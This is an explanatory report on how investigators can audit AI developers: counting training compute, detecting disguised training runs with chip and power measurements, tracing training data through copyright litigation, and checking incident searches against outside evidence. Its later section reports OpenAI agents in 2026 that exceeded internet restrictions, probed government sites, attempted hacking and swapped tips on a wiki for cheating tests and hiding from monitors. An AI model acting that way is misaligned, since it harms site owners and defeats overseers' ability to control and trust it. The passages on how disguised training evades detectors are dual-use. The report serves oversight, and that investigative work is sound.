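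A company that modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify it stays below the limit, and a second company that uses another 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the result may also stay below it. Fallback thresholds apply if a company can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute.

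### Split runs and reinforcement learning

Developers sometimes move a training run between clusters for ordinary reasons, such as a hardware failure or a cheaper contract. A developer that wanted to hide a run could do the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that many customers of a cloud provider may be working for a single actor, with one job split between them in sequence or in parallel.

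Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in four equal parts. It uses one cloud provider in November, another in December, an affiliate's cluster in January and its own in February. Each part takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so an investigator who checks only one cluster won't find a run near the EU threshold. One who asks only about the first calendar year will find half the total.

EU rules require the developer to add the four parts together, because each begins with weights from the one before. An investigator can connect the parts through checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. The December run must load a checkpoint from November, and somebody must have transferred that file between the two providers. Configuration files, transfer logs and matching hashes can all provide evidence of this. The investigator should also ask about every run that was in progress during the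 period, including those that began earlier or finished later.

Reinforcement learning is also difficult to account for, because a scheduler may label most of the work as inference. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, another program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts is the same operation as answering users, often uses the same software, and can take much more chip time than adjusting the weights.

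Suppose that 8 million of the 25 million inference hours in the balance above were used to generate such attempts, at 20% utilisation. That would add about 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer had counted only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the rest of the model's training, the true total would be above the 10²⁵ threshold. The guidelines' annex on training compute does not mention reinforcement learning by name, but their general rule covers all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, so these attempts probably count. An investigator can look for them by checking whether the outputs of an "inference" job went to users or into a training system.

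### Telling training from other work

Researchers have also tried to identify training from the physical behaviour of the chips, which would make investigators less dependent on labels. This work largely began with *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed a three-part system. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, developers would keep enough records to show inspectors which training run had produced those weights, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large untracked supply. A snapshot that matched none of the developer's records would be direct evidence of an undeclared run.

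Later proposals added other signals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests on-chip meters that count clock cycles, and lists signs of large-scale training such as the number of chips, their steady high utilisation and the pattern of communication between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the number format is a poor sign because some developers train large models in the low-precision formats that people associate with inference.

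#### Measurements from the chip

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the first extensive tests of whether software can detect disguised training. The researchers used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, and collected them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. When they disguised the training in ways that were new to the software, it detected only 43% to 87% of the hardest cases.

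The software also wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 750,000 of the 25 million chip-hours of inference in the example. Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the developer cannot alter the measurements, but a developer that controls the software on its own chips could forge the measurements unless the hardware prevented it.

#### Measurements from outside the chip

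Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around a chip's power cables. The auditor would own the probe, so the developer could not change its readings through software. On one Nvidia H200, a classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The most effective of four ways to disguise training reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when training updates the weights raised detection to at least 98%.

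Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe, but the software learned only the declared work, in this case inference and idling, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

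The system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to combine alarms from many chips before acting on them.

This method depends on a recording that contains all of the permitted work and nothing else. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm almost continuously while the chip was idle, so inspectors would soon notice the mistake. But if the developer secretly ran training during the recording, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal and later fail to flag it. Inspectors can test for this by running known training themselves, but the test did not expose every corrupted recording.

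A probe on every chip would be expensive, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a single power meter for a whole building could detect training. During ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Detecting that rhythm would require at least two meter readings a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of runs, but in a small training experiment it required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

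These simulated results may not hold in a real data centre, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from one and had to build their own model of how inference uses power. They also note that the meter would detect any regular rhythm of the right kind, so a large batch of inference jobs could look like training.

None of the four detection studies lists reinforcement learning among the types of training it tested. Reinforcement learning involves long periods of generation, which could look like inference to a chip-level classifier and could interrupt the regular pattern used to detect training from a building's meter. An investigator can reasonably use these tools to choose which jobs to examine, but should not accept a job as inference just because a classifier did not flag it.

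### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have long used a similar balance. For each plant, they take the material present at the start of a period, add what arrived, and subtract what left and what remains. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes and equipment.

A small percentage error can conceal a dangerous amount of nuclear material or computation. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, or 80 kilograms. According to figures in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a weapon requires 1 to 6 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, depending on its explosive power and the builder's skill. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well as material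 accounting.

Even an exact balance covers only the plants that inspectors know about. Until the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on material that countries had declared. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that the discovery by inspectors in 1991 of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme exposed the flaw in checking declared facilities one by one. Over the next two years, the agency's governing bodies reaffirmed its right and duty to check whether a country's declarations were complete as well as correct. The IAEA also began a programme, known as 93+2, to improve its detection of secret activities.

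The IAEA's conclusions came to depend on how much access its inspectors had. In its statement for 2006, as reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the agency considered 78 countries that had full inspection agreements but had not brought into force the additional protocol, which gives inspectors broader access. It concluded only that these countries' declared material had remained in peaceful use. Similarly, an auditor who has checked only a developer's declared training runs should draw conclusions only about those runs.

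The comparison fails in several respects. Inspectors can weigh plutonium again if they doubt a figure, but a computation leaves nothing to measure afterwards except its outputs and whatever records somebody kept. The same chips can also serve users in the morning and train a model in the afternoon, so inspectors who find them in the right building learn little about what they were used for last month.

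Late detection is a bigger problem with AI models than with plutonium. Inspectors who discover missing plutonium may still be able to recover it, but a developer can copy a finished model onto a few drives within hours. A quarterly balance that revealed a hidden 90-day training run might therefore come too late to prevent the model's use or spread. No international agency has a right to inspect AI data centres, either.

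AI developers' chips should be easier to account for than plutonium, which can get lost in pipes and waste. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Inspectors with access to the sellers' records and every site could count the chips almost exactly, though they would still have to estimate how much computing the chips had done.

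## Tracing training data

Even an exact count of chip-hours doesn't show what data a model learned from. To find that out, an investigator has to trace each dataset's lineage, which is its history from where the developer obtained it to the training runs that used it. Developers have many ordinary reasons to rename, merge and delete data, and each of these steps can break the trail.

### From download to model

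OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a copyright lawsuit by book authors, describes a typical sequence. OpenAI gathers text, removes duplicates, converts the words into tokens and splits the result into excerpts. The training software then picks excerpts at random. The table adds the stages before and after, with the records that developers usually have for each stage.

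| Stage | Usual record | How the link to the source can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Download, purchase or licence | Download log, invoice, contract | An employee uses a torrent program that keeps no log |
| Storage | Folder names, file lists, access logs | A team renames the folder or copies it to another team's storage |
| Extraction and filtering | Scripts, counts of files kept and removed | The script strips out web addresses and copyright notices |
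| Deduplication | List of removed duplicates | The software keeps one copy and forgets where the others came from |
| Mixing | File that sets each dataset's share | Several datasets go in under one new name |
| Training | Run configuration, order of the data, checkpoints | The log lists numbered blocks of tokens instead of documents |
| Fine-tuning | Example lists, contractors' work, other models' outputs | A model rewrites a source and nobody records which one |

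Extracting readable text from webpages often removes the copyright notices that investigators need to identify the text's owner. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI argues that raw webpages consist largely of code, and that its scripts remove copyright notices only as a side effect of extracting the readable text. News publishers claim that the removal was intentional.

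Deduplication can also make a source look less important than it was. If several websites carry the same newspaper article, the software may keep only a reposted copy. An auditor who counts articles by web domain will then attribute the article to the reposting site instead of the newspaper.

A model may be trained on only part of a dataset. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that a dataset called Books2 held 55 billion tokens and supplied 8% of the 300 billion tokens used in training. That is 24 billion tokens, so the model was trained on less than half of Books2. To establish which part, an investigator would need either a record of the order in which the software drew the data, or the random seed (the starting number for its random choices) and the code to reproduce that order.

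Training data is probably hardest to trace when a model has rewritten it. Suppose a developer has a model turn 10,000 textbooks into questions and answers, then deletes the textbooks. The new dataset may share almost no sentences with the originals. If the developer kept the prompts from the rewriting job, they would show the connection.

### One dataset under two names

Suppose a research team downloads 1 million e-books into a folder called "shelf_a". A product team copies the folder and extracts the plain text. The product team then drops 280,000 books that are badly scanned or not in English, adds 60,000 reports from elsewhere, and calls the result "longform_v3". A year later, a lawyer asks the research team to delete shelf_a. The team deletes it and truthfully confirms the deletion. The data map lists both datasets but doesn't show that longform_v3 was made from shelf_a.

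An investigator searches the training configurations for "shelf_a" and finds one run. To check whether the books survive elsewhere, the investigator restores shelf_a from a backup and compares its file hashes with those of every file in storage. Nothing in longform_v3 matches, because converting an e-book to plain text changes the file.

Comparing the text works better. The investigator draws 500 random documents from longform_v3 and finds that 460 of them (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 94%) share long passages with books in shelf_a, so longform_v3 consists mostly of the deleted books. The investigator also samples 500 books from shelf_a and finds 360 of them in longform_v3, so the product team left out more than a quarter of the books.

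The investigator then searches the configurations for "longform_v3" and finds three more runs. The search under the first name had found only one of the four. Without a backup, the investigator could have compared titles in an old file list, or checked the storage logs for accounts that had copied shelf_a before its deletion.

### The inspection of OpenAI's training data

Copyright lawsuits provide the best public evidence of how such searches go in practice. In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, the publishers began asking OpenAI in February 2024 which of their articles it had used to train its models. In a joint letter to the court on 1 November 2024, OpenAI and the News Plaintiffs (the Times and the Daily News group of papers) set out their dispute over who should find this out.

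The publishers argued that OpenAI should search the data itself, since only OpenAI had it. OpenAI replied that it could not easily identify particular articles in several hundred terabytes of unorganised text, and that court rules allowed it to let the publishers inspect the data as it was. OpenAI loaded the data onto a system it had built for the purpose, and the publishers' lawyers and experts ran the searches. OpenAI said the data had been available since early June, but the two sides did not agree on inspection rules until October.

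The publishers reported nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week. OpenAI blamed badly formed searches that had overwhelmed its file system. By 1 November, the publishers had spent 27 person-days on the inspection and found millions of their works, but could not tell how many more there were. They asked the court to order OpenAI to say which works it had used for each family of models. OpenAI objected that their latest requests covered nearly 20 million works and amounted to almost 500 million separate questions.

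The arrangement had the advantage of letting the publishers choose their own search methods. But OpenAI still determined which data they could search, because it had promised to provide the pretraining data (the data for a model's main, initial training) that it located "after a reasonable search". The publishers could not have found a dataset that OpenAI had overlooked, or articles that it had used only in fine-tuning.

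On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of two dedicated machines, according to the publishers' letter quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. The publishers had no reason to think this was deliberate. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or file names, Wiggers (2024) reports in *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*. The publishers said they could therefore no longer use the results to show where their articles had gone into the models, and had to repeat the work. The two sides disagreed over whether OpenAI had deleted evidence or reformatted it, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined Discovery; Judge Denies Motion To Compel* (2024).

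The original training data survived, so the searches could be run again. An inspector can avoid most of this trouble by saving a copy of the results elsewhere every day. If the data is too sensitive to leave the company's premises, a neutral third party could hold an encrypted copy.

The most important claim surfaced much later, when Vinnie Monaco, OpenAI's unprepared witness, had to testify again. The publishers say he testified that OpenAI had run multiple searches for their content, and they claim it did so even before the first of them sued, according to The Insider's *СМИ во главе с The New York Times потребовали наказать OpenAI*. OpenAI disputes the allegations. Wang (2026), in *Opinion and Order*, found that repeated objections during Monaco's first testimony, and his resulting answers, had impeded fair questioning.

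If the publishers are right, they spent months repeating work that OpenAI had partly done. An investigator should therefore ask for both the training data and a list of earlier searches of it, with the search terms and results.

By September 2026, the court had not decided whether to penalise OpenAI or whether training on the articles was lawful. On 4 September, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers asked for a ruling without a trial. The final written replies were due on 6 November, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

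### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

The authors suing OpenAI sought two deleted datasets and the reasons for their deletion. *Opinion & Order*, a ruling by the district judge (Stein, 2026), sets out the basic facts. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that distributes pirated books. OpenAI made the two datasets from LibGen books, used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted them in mid-2022.

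OpenAI's staff called the datasets "Libgen1" and "Libgen2", according to Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), but the published GPT-3 paper called them "Books1" and "Books2". The plaintiffs call this concealment. Whatever the motive, a reader of the paper could not have known that Books2 came from a pirate site. A Slack channel about removing the data was also renamed, from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear", according to Magistrate Judge Wang's order of November 2025. A keyword search for "libgen" could easily miss messages posted under the new name.

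After the authors sued, OpenAI looked for surviving copies of both datasets and gave the authors the versions it recovered, which they contend are incomplete. The deletion also produced records, which the authors cite, but the public version of their brief redacts what those records show. An investigator should ask for such records whenever a dataset is gone, because a list of deleted files may identify its contents almost as well as the files would.

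OpenAI's explanation for the deletion changed during the lawsuit. In March 2024 its lawyers wrote that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". In January 2025 one of its in-house lawyers testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision. OpenAI withdrew the statement about non-use that June, and later said that all its reasons for the deletion were covered by legal privilege. Wang ruled in November that OpenAI had waived the privilege, partly by changing its position. Stein overturned her ruling on 6 February 2026. He held that OpenAI had not waived privilege by saying the datasets were no longer in use, because that statement revealed no legal advice.

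Stein's ruling doesn't settle why OpenAI deleted the books, and the authors may never see the messages that would explain it. In a passage quoted by LegalReader, Wang noted that OpenAI says it has never deleted any other training dataset. That makes routine tidying less plausible as the whole explanation, but it doesn't establish another one.

The authors got further by challenging individual documents. In October 2025, Wang read 20 documents that OpenAI had withheld or redacted and rejected most of its privilege claims, according to a letter from Class Plaintiffs (2025). The documents were not a random sample, so nobody can generalize from them to everything OpenAI withheld. Even so, the result shows why a judge or neutral lawyer should read some withheld documents instead of relying on a company's labels.

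People who know where data came from often leave before anyone asks them about it. In November 2025, the authors suing OpenAI asked the court to make the company search the files of Jack Clark and Daniela Amodei, who had left in 2020 to help found Anthropic. The plaintiffs cited "significant gaps in discovery", according to Bloomberg Law's *Authors Suing OpenAI Over ChatGPT Want Anthropic Founders' Files* (2025).

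OpenAI maintains that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were the only models in the case trained on material downloaded from LibGen. That statement could be true even if OpenAI trained later models on copies of the same books from another source. The authors allege that OpenAI obtained books elsewhere, though their public brief redacts most of the details. An investigator should ask about the books as well as the website they came from.

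### Book downloads at Anthropic and Meta

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors' first complaint, filed in August 2024, was about Books3, a collection of pirated books. Evidence from Anthropic's files later showed much larger downloads. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded about 196,000 books in Books3, at least 5 million copies from LibGen and at least 2 million from the site Pirate Library Mirror. It had kept pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them again. Alsup held that training on books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

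The quality of the records then affected who could sue together. Alsup allowed a class action over LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, whose downloads came with catalogues of titles and authors. He refused one over Books3 because its books would have been much harder to identify. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement covered about 482,000 works, far fewer than the 7 million files, because many files were duplicates and many books did not meet the requirements on copyright registration and identifying numbers. An investigator who counts files can therefore greatly overstate the number of works.

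In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors wanted to know whether Meta had trained its Llama models on their books and how it had obtained them. Meta searched its own files, and the authors complained that it produced some of the most important documents only as the exchange of evidence was closing in December 2024. In one message, an engineer said torrenting from a company laptop didn't feel right. Another document indicated that staff were allowed to use LibGen after raising the matter with "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg.

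These records led the authors to add a claim that Meta had also distributed the books, because torrent programs usually upload pieces of a file to other users while downloading it. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training was fair use on the evidence before him, which he thought included little about harm to the market for books. He left the distribution claim for later.

### Matching text and testing outputs

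Investigators have several technical ways to check documents and employees' statements. The simplest is to compare a known text with the stored data. Comparing hashes finds only exact copies, so investigators usually look for shared sequences of words.

PPC Land reports that the Times and Daily News publishers count an article as copied if at least 80% of its three-word sequences appear in OpenAI's version and the two texts share a sequence of 16 words. In a 502-word article, which has 500 three-word sequences, changing one word in the middle alters three of them. Thirty scattered changes therefore alter up to 90 sequences, or 18%, and the article still counts as copied. Forty changes can alter 24%, in which case the article no longer counts, although a human reader would recognise it at once.

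A strict threshold for matching text is sensible in court because it excludes articles that share only quotations or stock phrases. But it also misses translations, short excerpts and synthetic rewrites. And a match doesn't establish which website the developer copied from, since several newspapers may print the same agency report.

An outsider without access to the training data can instead try to make the model repeat it. In the news case, the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and got partial copies of less than 2.6% of the works they tested, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI reasonably presents this as evidence that its models rarely reproduce articles, but it is poor evidence about what the models were trained on. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts contend that 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works in the case, or 58%, were used in training.

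The same gap appeared in *Kadrey*, where Meta had used the authors' books but testing got Llama to repeat no more than about 50 words from any of them. Filters that block the reproduction of protected text widen the gap. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million chat logs from before it began this blocking, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An investigator who tests a model's outputs should likewise ask for a version without such a filter.

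### Membership inference

A model may assign unusually high probability to a text even if it won't reproduce it. Membership inference uses this to estimate whether the text was in the training data. In the simplest version, the tester measures the probability the model gives each successive word and treats high probabilities as a sign that the model was trained on the text.

Researchers often grade such tests by the chance that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect test gives 100%. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2024) found that existing tests did barely better than guessing in most cases, because large models are usually trained on each text only once or a few times and new articles often resemble old ones.

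A stronger test compares the model with many others, some trained on the text and some not. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained many models with up to 1 billion parameters to run this test. The score stayed below 70% under realistic conditions. Only a leading developer could afford to do the same for a frontier model.

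Test results can mislead even when the rate of false alarms is low. Suppose a developer trained on 1,000 of a publisher's 10,000 articles, and a test detects 10% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 100 articles correctly and 90 wrongly, and miss 900. A negative result therefore does not rule out that the developer trained on an article, and a positive result in this example has only about a 53% chance of being correct.

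The false-alarm rate is hard to establish. Zhang, Das, Kamath and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a tester needs to know how the same model would have behaved if it had not been trained on the text. Comparing old articles with new ones doesn't show this, because the test may only be detecting the articles' age.

They recommend planting random text instead. A publisher could generate 1,000 random strings, publish one chosen at random and keep the others secret. If a model wasn't trained on the published string, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will rate that string as more predictable than the other 999. But text that appears only once in the training data has little effect on a model. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov, Faysse and colleagues (2024) had to repeat 100-token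 sequences 1,000 times to reach a detection score of 75% on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Deduplication could remove most of those copies before training.

### Proof of training data

A cooperative developer can offer much better evidence. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud introduced the idea of a proof of training data, a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights.

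The developer gives the verifier the data, the training code and checkpoints saved during the run. It also commits to a random seed in advance, so that it can't later choose a convenient starting point or data order. The verifier picks some intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training for each, and checks that the resulting weights agree with the developer's. Another test needs less computation. For a short time after training on data, a model fits that data unusually well. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data declared for the preceding interval, the developer probably trained on something else.

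In experiments on small models, Choi and colleagues caught a wide range of attempts to cheat. How much a verifier would catch in a large run depends on how much of the training it can repeat. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer used undeclared data in 10 of them. Repeating 50 random intervals takes about 5% of the original computation and has a 40% chance of including at least one of the 10.

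The developer could also mix a little undeclared data into every interval. Different chips produce slightly different results from the same calculation, so the verifier has to accept small discrepancies and might miss a small addition. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed the discrepancies between three types of Nvidia chip, but only on models thousands of times smaller than today's largest.

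Cryptography could in principle let the developer prove it did the calculation correctly without revealing the data, but this is still far too slow. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas, Katz and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters.

Even a perfect proof would cover only the last part of the data's lineage. It could establish that the developer produced the model from longform_v3, but the developer could still falsely claim to have licensed books that it took from a pirate site. The verifier would need download logs, contracts and payment records to check that claim. The proof also wouldn't reveal a second model that the developer never submitted.

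### The EU's public summary

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Providers use it to describe the main public datasets, data from private suppliers, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, along with the measures they took to respect copyright. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

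An outsider can verify some of this. If a provider names a public dataset, a publisher can download it and search for its own articles. If the summary lists the publisher's website among the scraped domains, the publisher can look for the provider's crawler in its own server logs.

The summary is much less useful for finding out what a provider left out. Large providers must list only the top 10% of scraped domains, measured by the amount of content taken, so a provider that scraped 2 million domains can leave 1.8 million off the list. A small newspaper's absence is therefore very weak evidence that its articles weren't used, and they may also have come in through a public dataset or a site that reposted them. On the template, providers report the amount of text only in broad ranges, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so an outsider can't add up the listed sources and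 notice that one is missing.

Providers have good reason to keep the rest private, since the choice and mixture of data is one of their main commercial secrets. The Commission chose not to require a list of individual works. But it can demand the underlying records under Article 91, and could start from the summary. For instance, it could ask for the complete list of domains and compare it with the crawler's logs and the names in the training configurations.

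## Checking the results against outside evidence and reporting the gaps

Records the developer doesn't hold are the strongest test of whether a search of its internal records was complete, because the developer can't lose, edit or overlook them. For example, a publisher can use its own server logs to check which pages a developer's crawler visited. Investigators can likewise test a search for safety incidents by checking whether it found the incidents that appear in outside records.

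Website owners log the time and network address of each request, and cloud and network providers can often tell which customer was using an address. Testing partners keep their own transcripts. Researchers look for traces in public archives, and journalists hear from employees who might not speak to an auditor chosen by their employer. Current and former staff can describe incidents that nobody entered in a tracker. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted an employee who had told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company, and he asked the company for a list of them.

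Outside evidence has gaps too. A website owner may delete logs after a few weeks, and an incident that stayed inside the developer's network may leave no trace elsewhere.

### Who noticed first in 2026

OpenAI's agents interfered with several outside websites in May and June 2026. People discovered these three cases in different ways.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When OpenAI knew | When the people affected or the public learned |
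|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | May and June | A moderator, who deleted pages in June | Probably June, but OpenAI did not give a date | Early September, when Reuters reported it |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Apparently OpenAI, during its own review | August, by its account | 10 September, when OpenAI told Services Australia |
| US Education Department website | 17 June | Transluce, in a web archive | Unclear, as it was still investigating in late September | 25 September, when Transluce told the department |

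#### The German wiki

AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers, where they swapped tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August while looking for unauthorised agent activity, Reuters reported. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that about half the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI, and that public server logs pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

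The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (2026) claimed that nobody noticed until late August, but the same article describes moderators deleting the agents' pages in June. OpenAI probably knew by then too. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the editing stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the wiki. Unnamed employees also told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and its public statement did not give the date it learned of the activity. A visit proves only that somebody opened a page, but the combined evidence makes late discovery an unlikely reason for OpenAI's silence.

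OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, according to SiliconANGLE. But it handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. An investigator who had asked OpenAI only for security incidents could therefore have received an honest answer that left out the wiki. Such a request should also cover the research teams and use their terms for unwanted behaviour.

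The date of discovery can also matter legally. According to Nolan, the EU deadline for reporting serious incidents is 15 days, or two for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but would not give the date of the report.

#### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI model that was practising online research about medicines opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The portal holds no individual medical records. OpenAI told Services Australia about this on 10 September, 84 days later, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*.

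According to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company learned only in August of its agents' June activity on an Australian website. Agents also probed a second Australian site that month, so the spokesperson may have meant that one. If the statement covers the Medicare portal, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover the intrusion and another 10 to 40 days to report it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked and said it was prioritising them by severity.

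#### The Education Department

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, discovered the third case in Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used to fetch pages. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department website, including a crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. They told the department 100 days after the attempt. The department then checked its systems and found no sign of impact, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026).

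Google and Meta have also reported incidents involving their own agents, according to CNN, but CNN gave no dates of discovery for either company.

### Tracing an outside report into the company's records

The Education Department case shows how an investigator could use outside evidence to test an internal search. The archive recorded the time of each request to the second. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and Cable and colleagues matched nearly all of them to one question in DeepSearchQA, Google's public test of web research. An investigator inside OpenAI could therefore look for runs of that question on 17 June.

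That check would show whether the internal search had a coverage or detection failure. But if reviewers flagged the runs in July and nobody told the department, the search worked, and OpenAI would need to change how it decides what to disclose.

Outsiders can't always tell whose agents they have found. Canada's national archives received similar requests, which Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute to OpenAI. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists two finds from October for which the model and its operator are unknown.

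Public records are also incomplete. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) used a web-scanning service's public records to trace agent activity back to 6 March. It found no successful hacks but could not rule out successes through private scans or other routes. Representative Casar's letter to OpenAI (2026) dated the agents' first breach of the company's internet restrictions to 26 May. Both dates may be right, because the March requests could have come from another company's agents, or from OpenAI agents that were allowed to use the internet. OpenAI could help settle this by checking whether any of its runs sent the requests.

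### Estimating how many incidents both sides missed

Investigators can estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between an internal search and an outside one. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose an internal search finds 20 incidents, outsiders find 10, and 8 are common to both:

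- The internal search found 8 of the outsiders' 10, so its recall is about 80%.
- If 20 incidents are 80% of the total, the total is 20 ÷ 0.8, or 25.
- The two sides together know of 20 + 10 − 8, or 22, so about 3 remain unknown.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. Finding 8 out of 10 gives a 95% interval for recall of about 44% to 97%, so even if the two searches were independent, the total could be anywhere from the 22 already known to about 45.

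The two searches usually aren't independent, because both tend to find the same conspicuous cases. An agent that posts thousands of messages under OpenAI's name is easy to find, but both searches may miss one that quietly copies a file. The next table shows how 50 actual incidents could produce the same counts.

| | Actual incidents | Internal search finds | Outsiders find | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
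| Conspicuous | 20 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Quiet | 30 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 10 | 8 |

The estimate is still 25, half the true number. The outsiders' 10 incidents were mostly conspicuous, so they made the internal search look much better than it was. Estimating conspicuous and quiet incidents separately helps a little. It correctly gives about 20 conspicuous incidents, but it gives no estimate for the quiet ones because no quiet incident turned up in both searches.

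The estimate will also be too low if one side tells the other what it found. Suppose the internal search had originally found 18 incidents, 6 of them on the outsiders' list of 10. The estimate would be 18 × 10 ÷ 6, or 30. The developer then reads the outsiders' list, looks for the other four, confirms two and adds them to its own results. It now has 20 incidents, 8 of them on the outsiders' list, so the estimate falls to 25 although the search method has not improved. To avoid this, both sides should give dated lists to a third party before they share their findings with each other.

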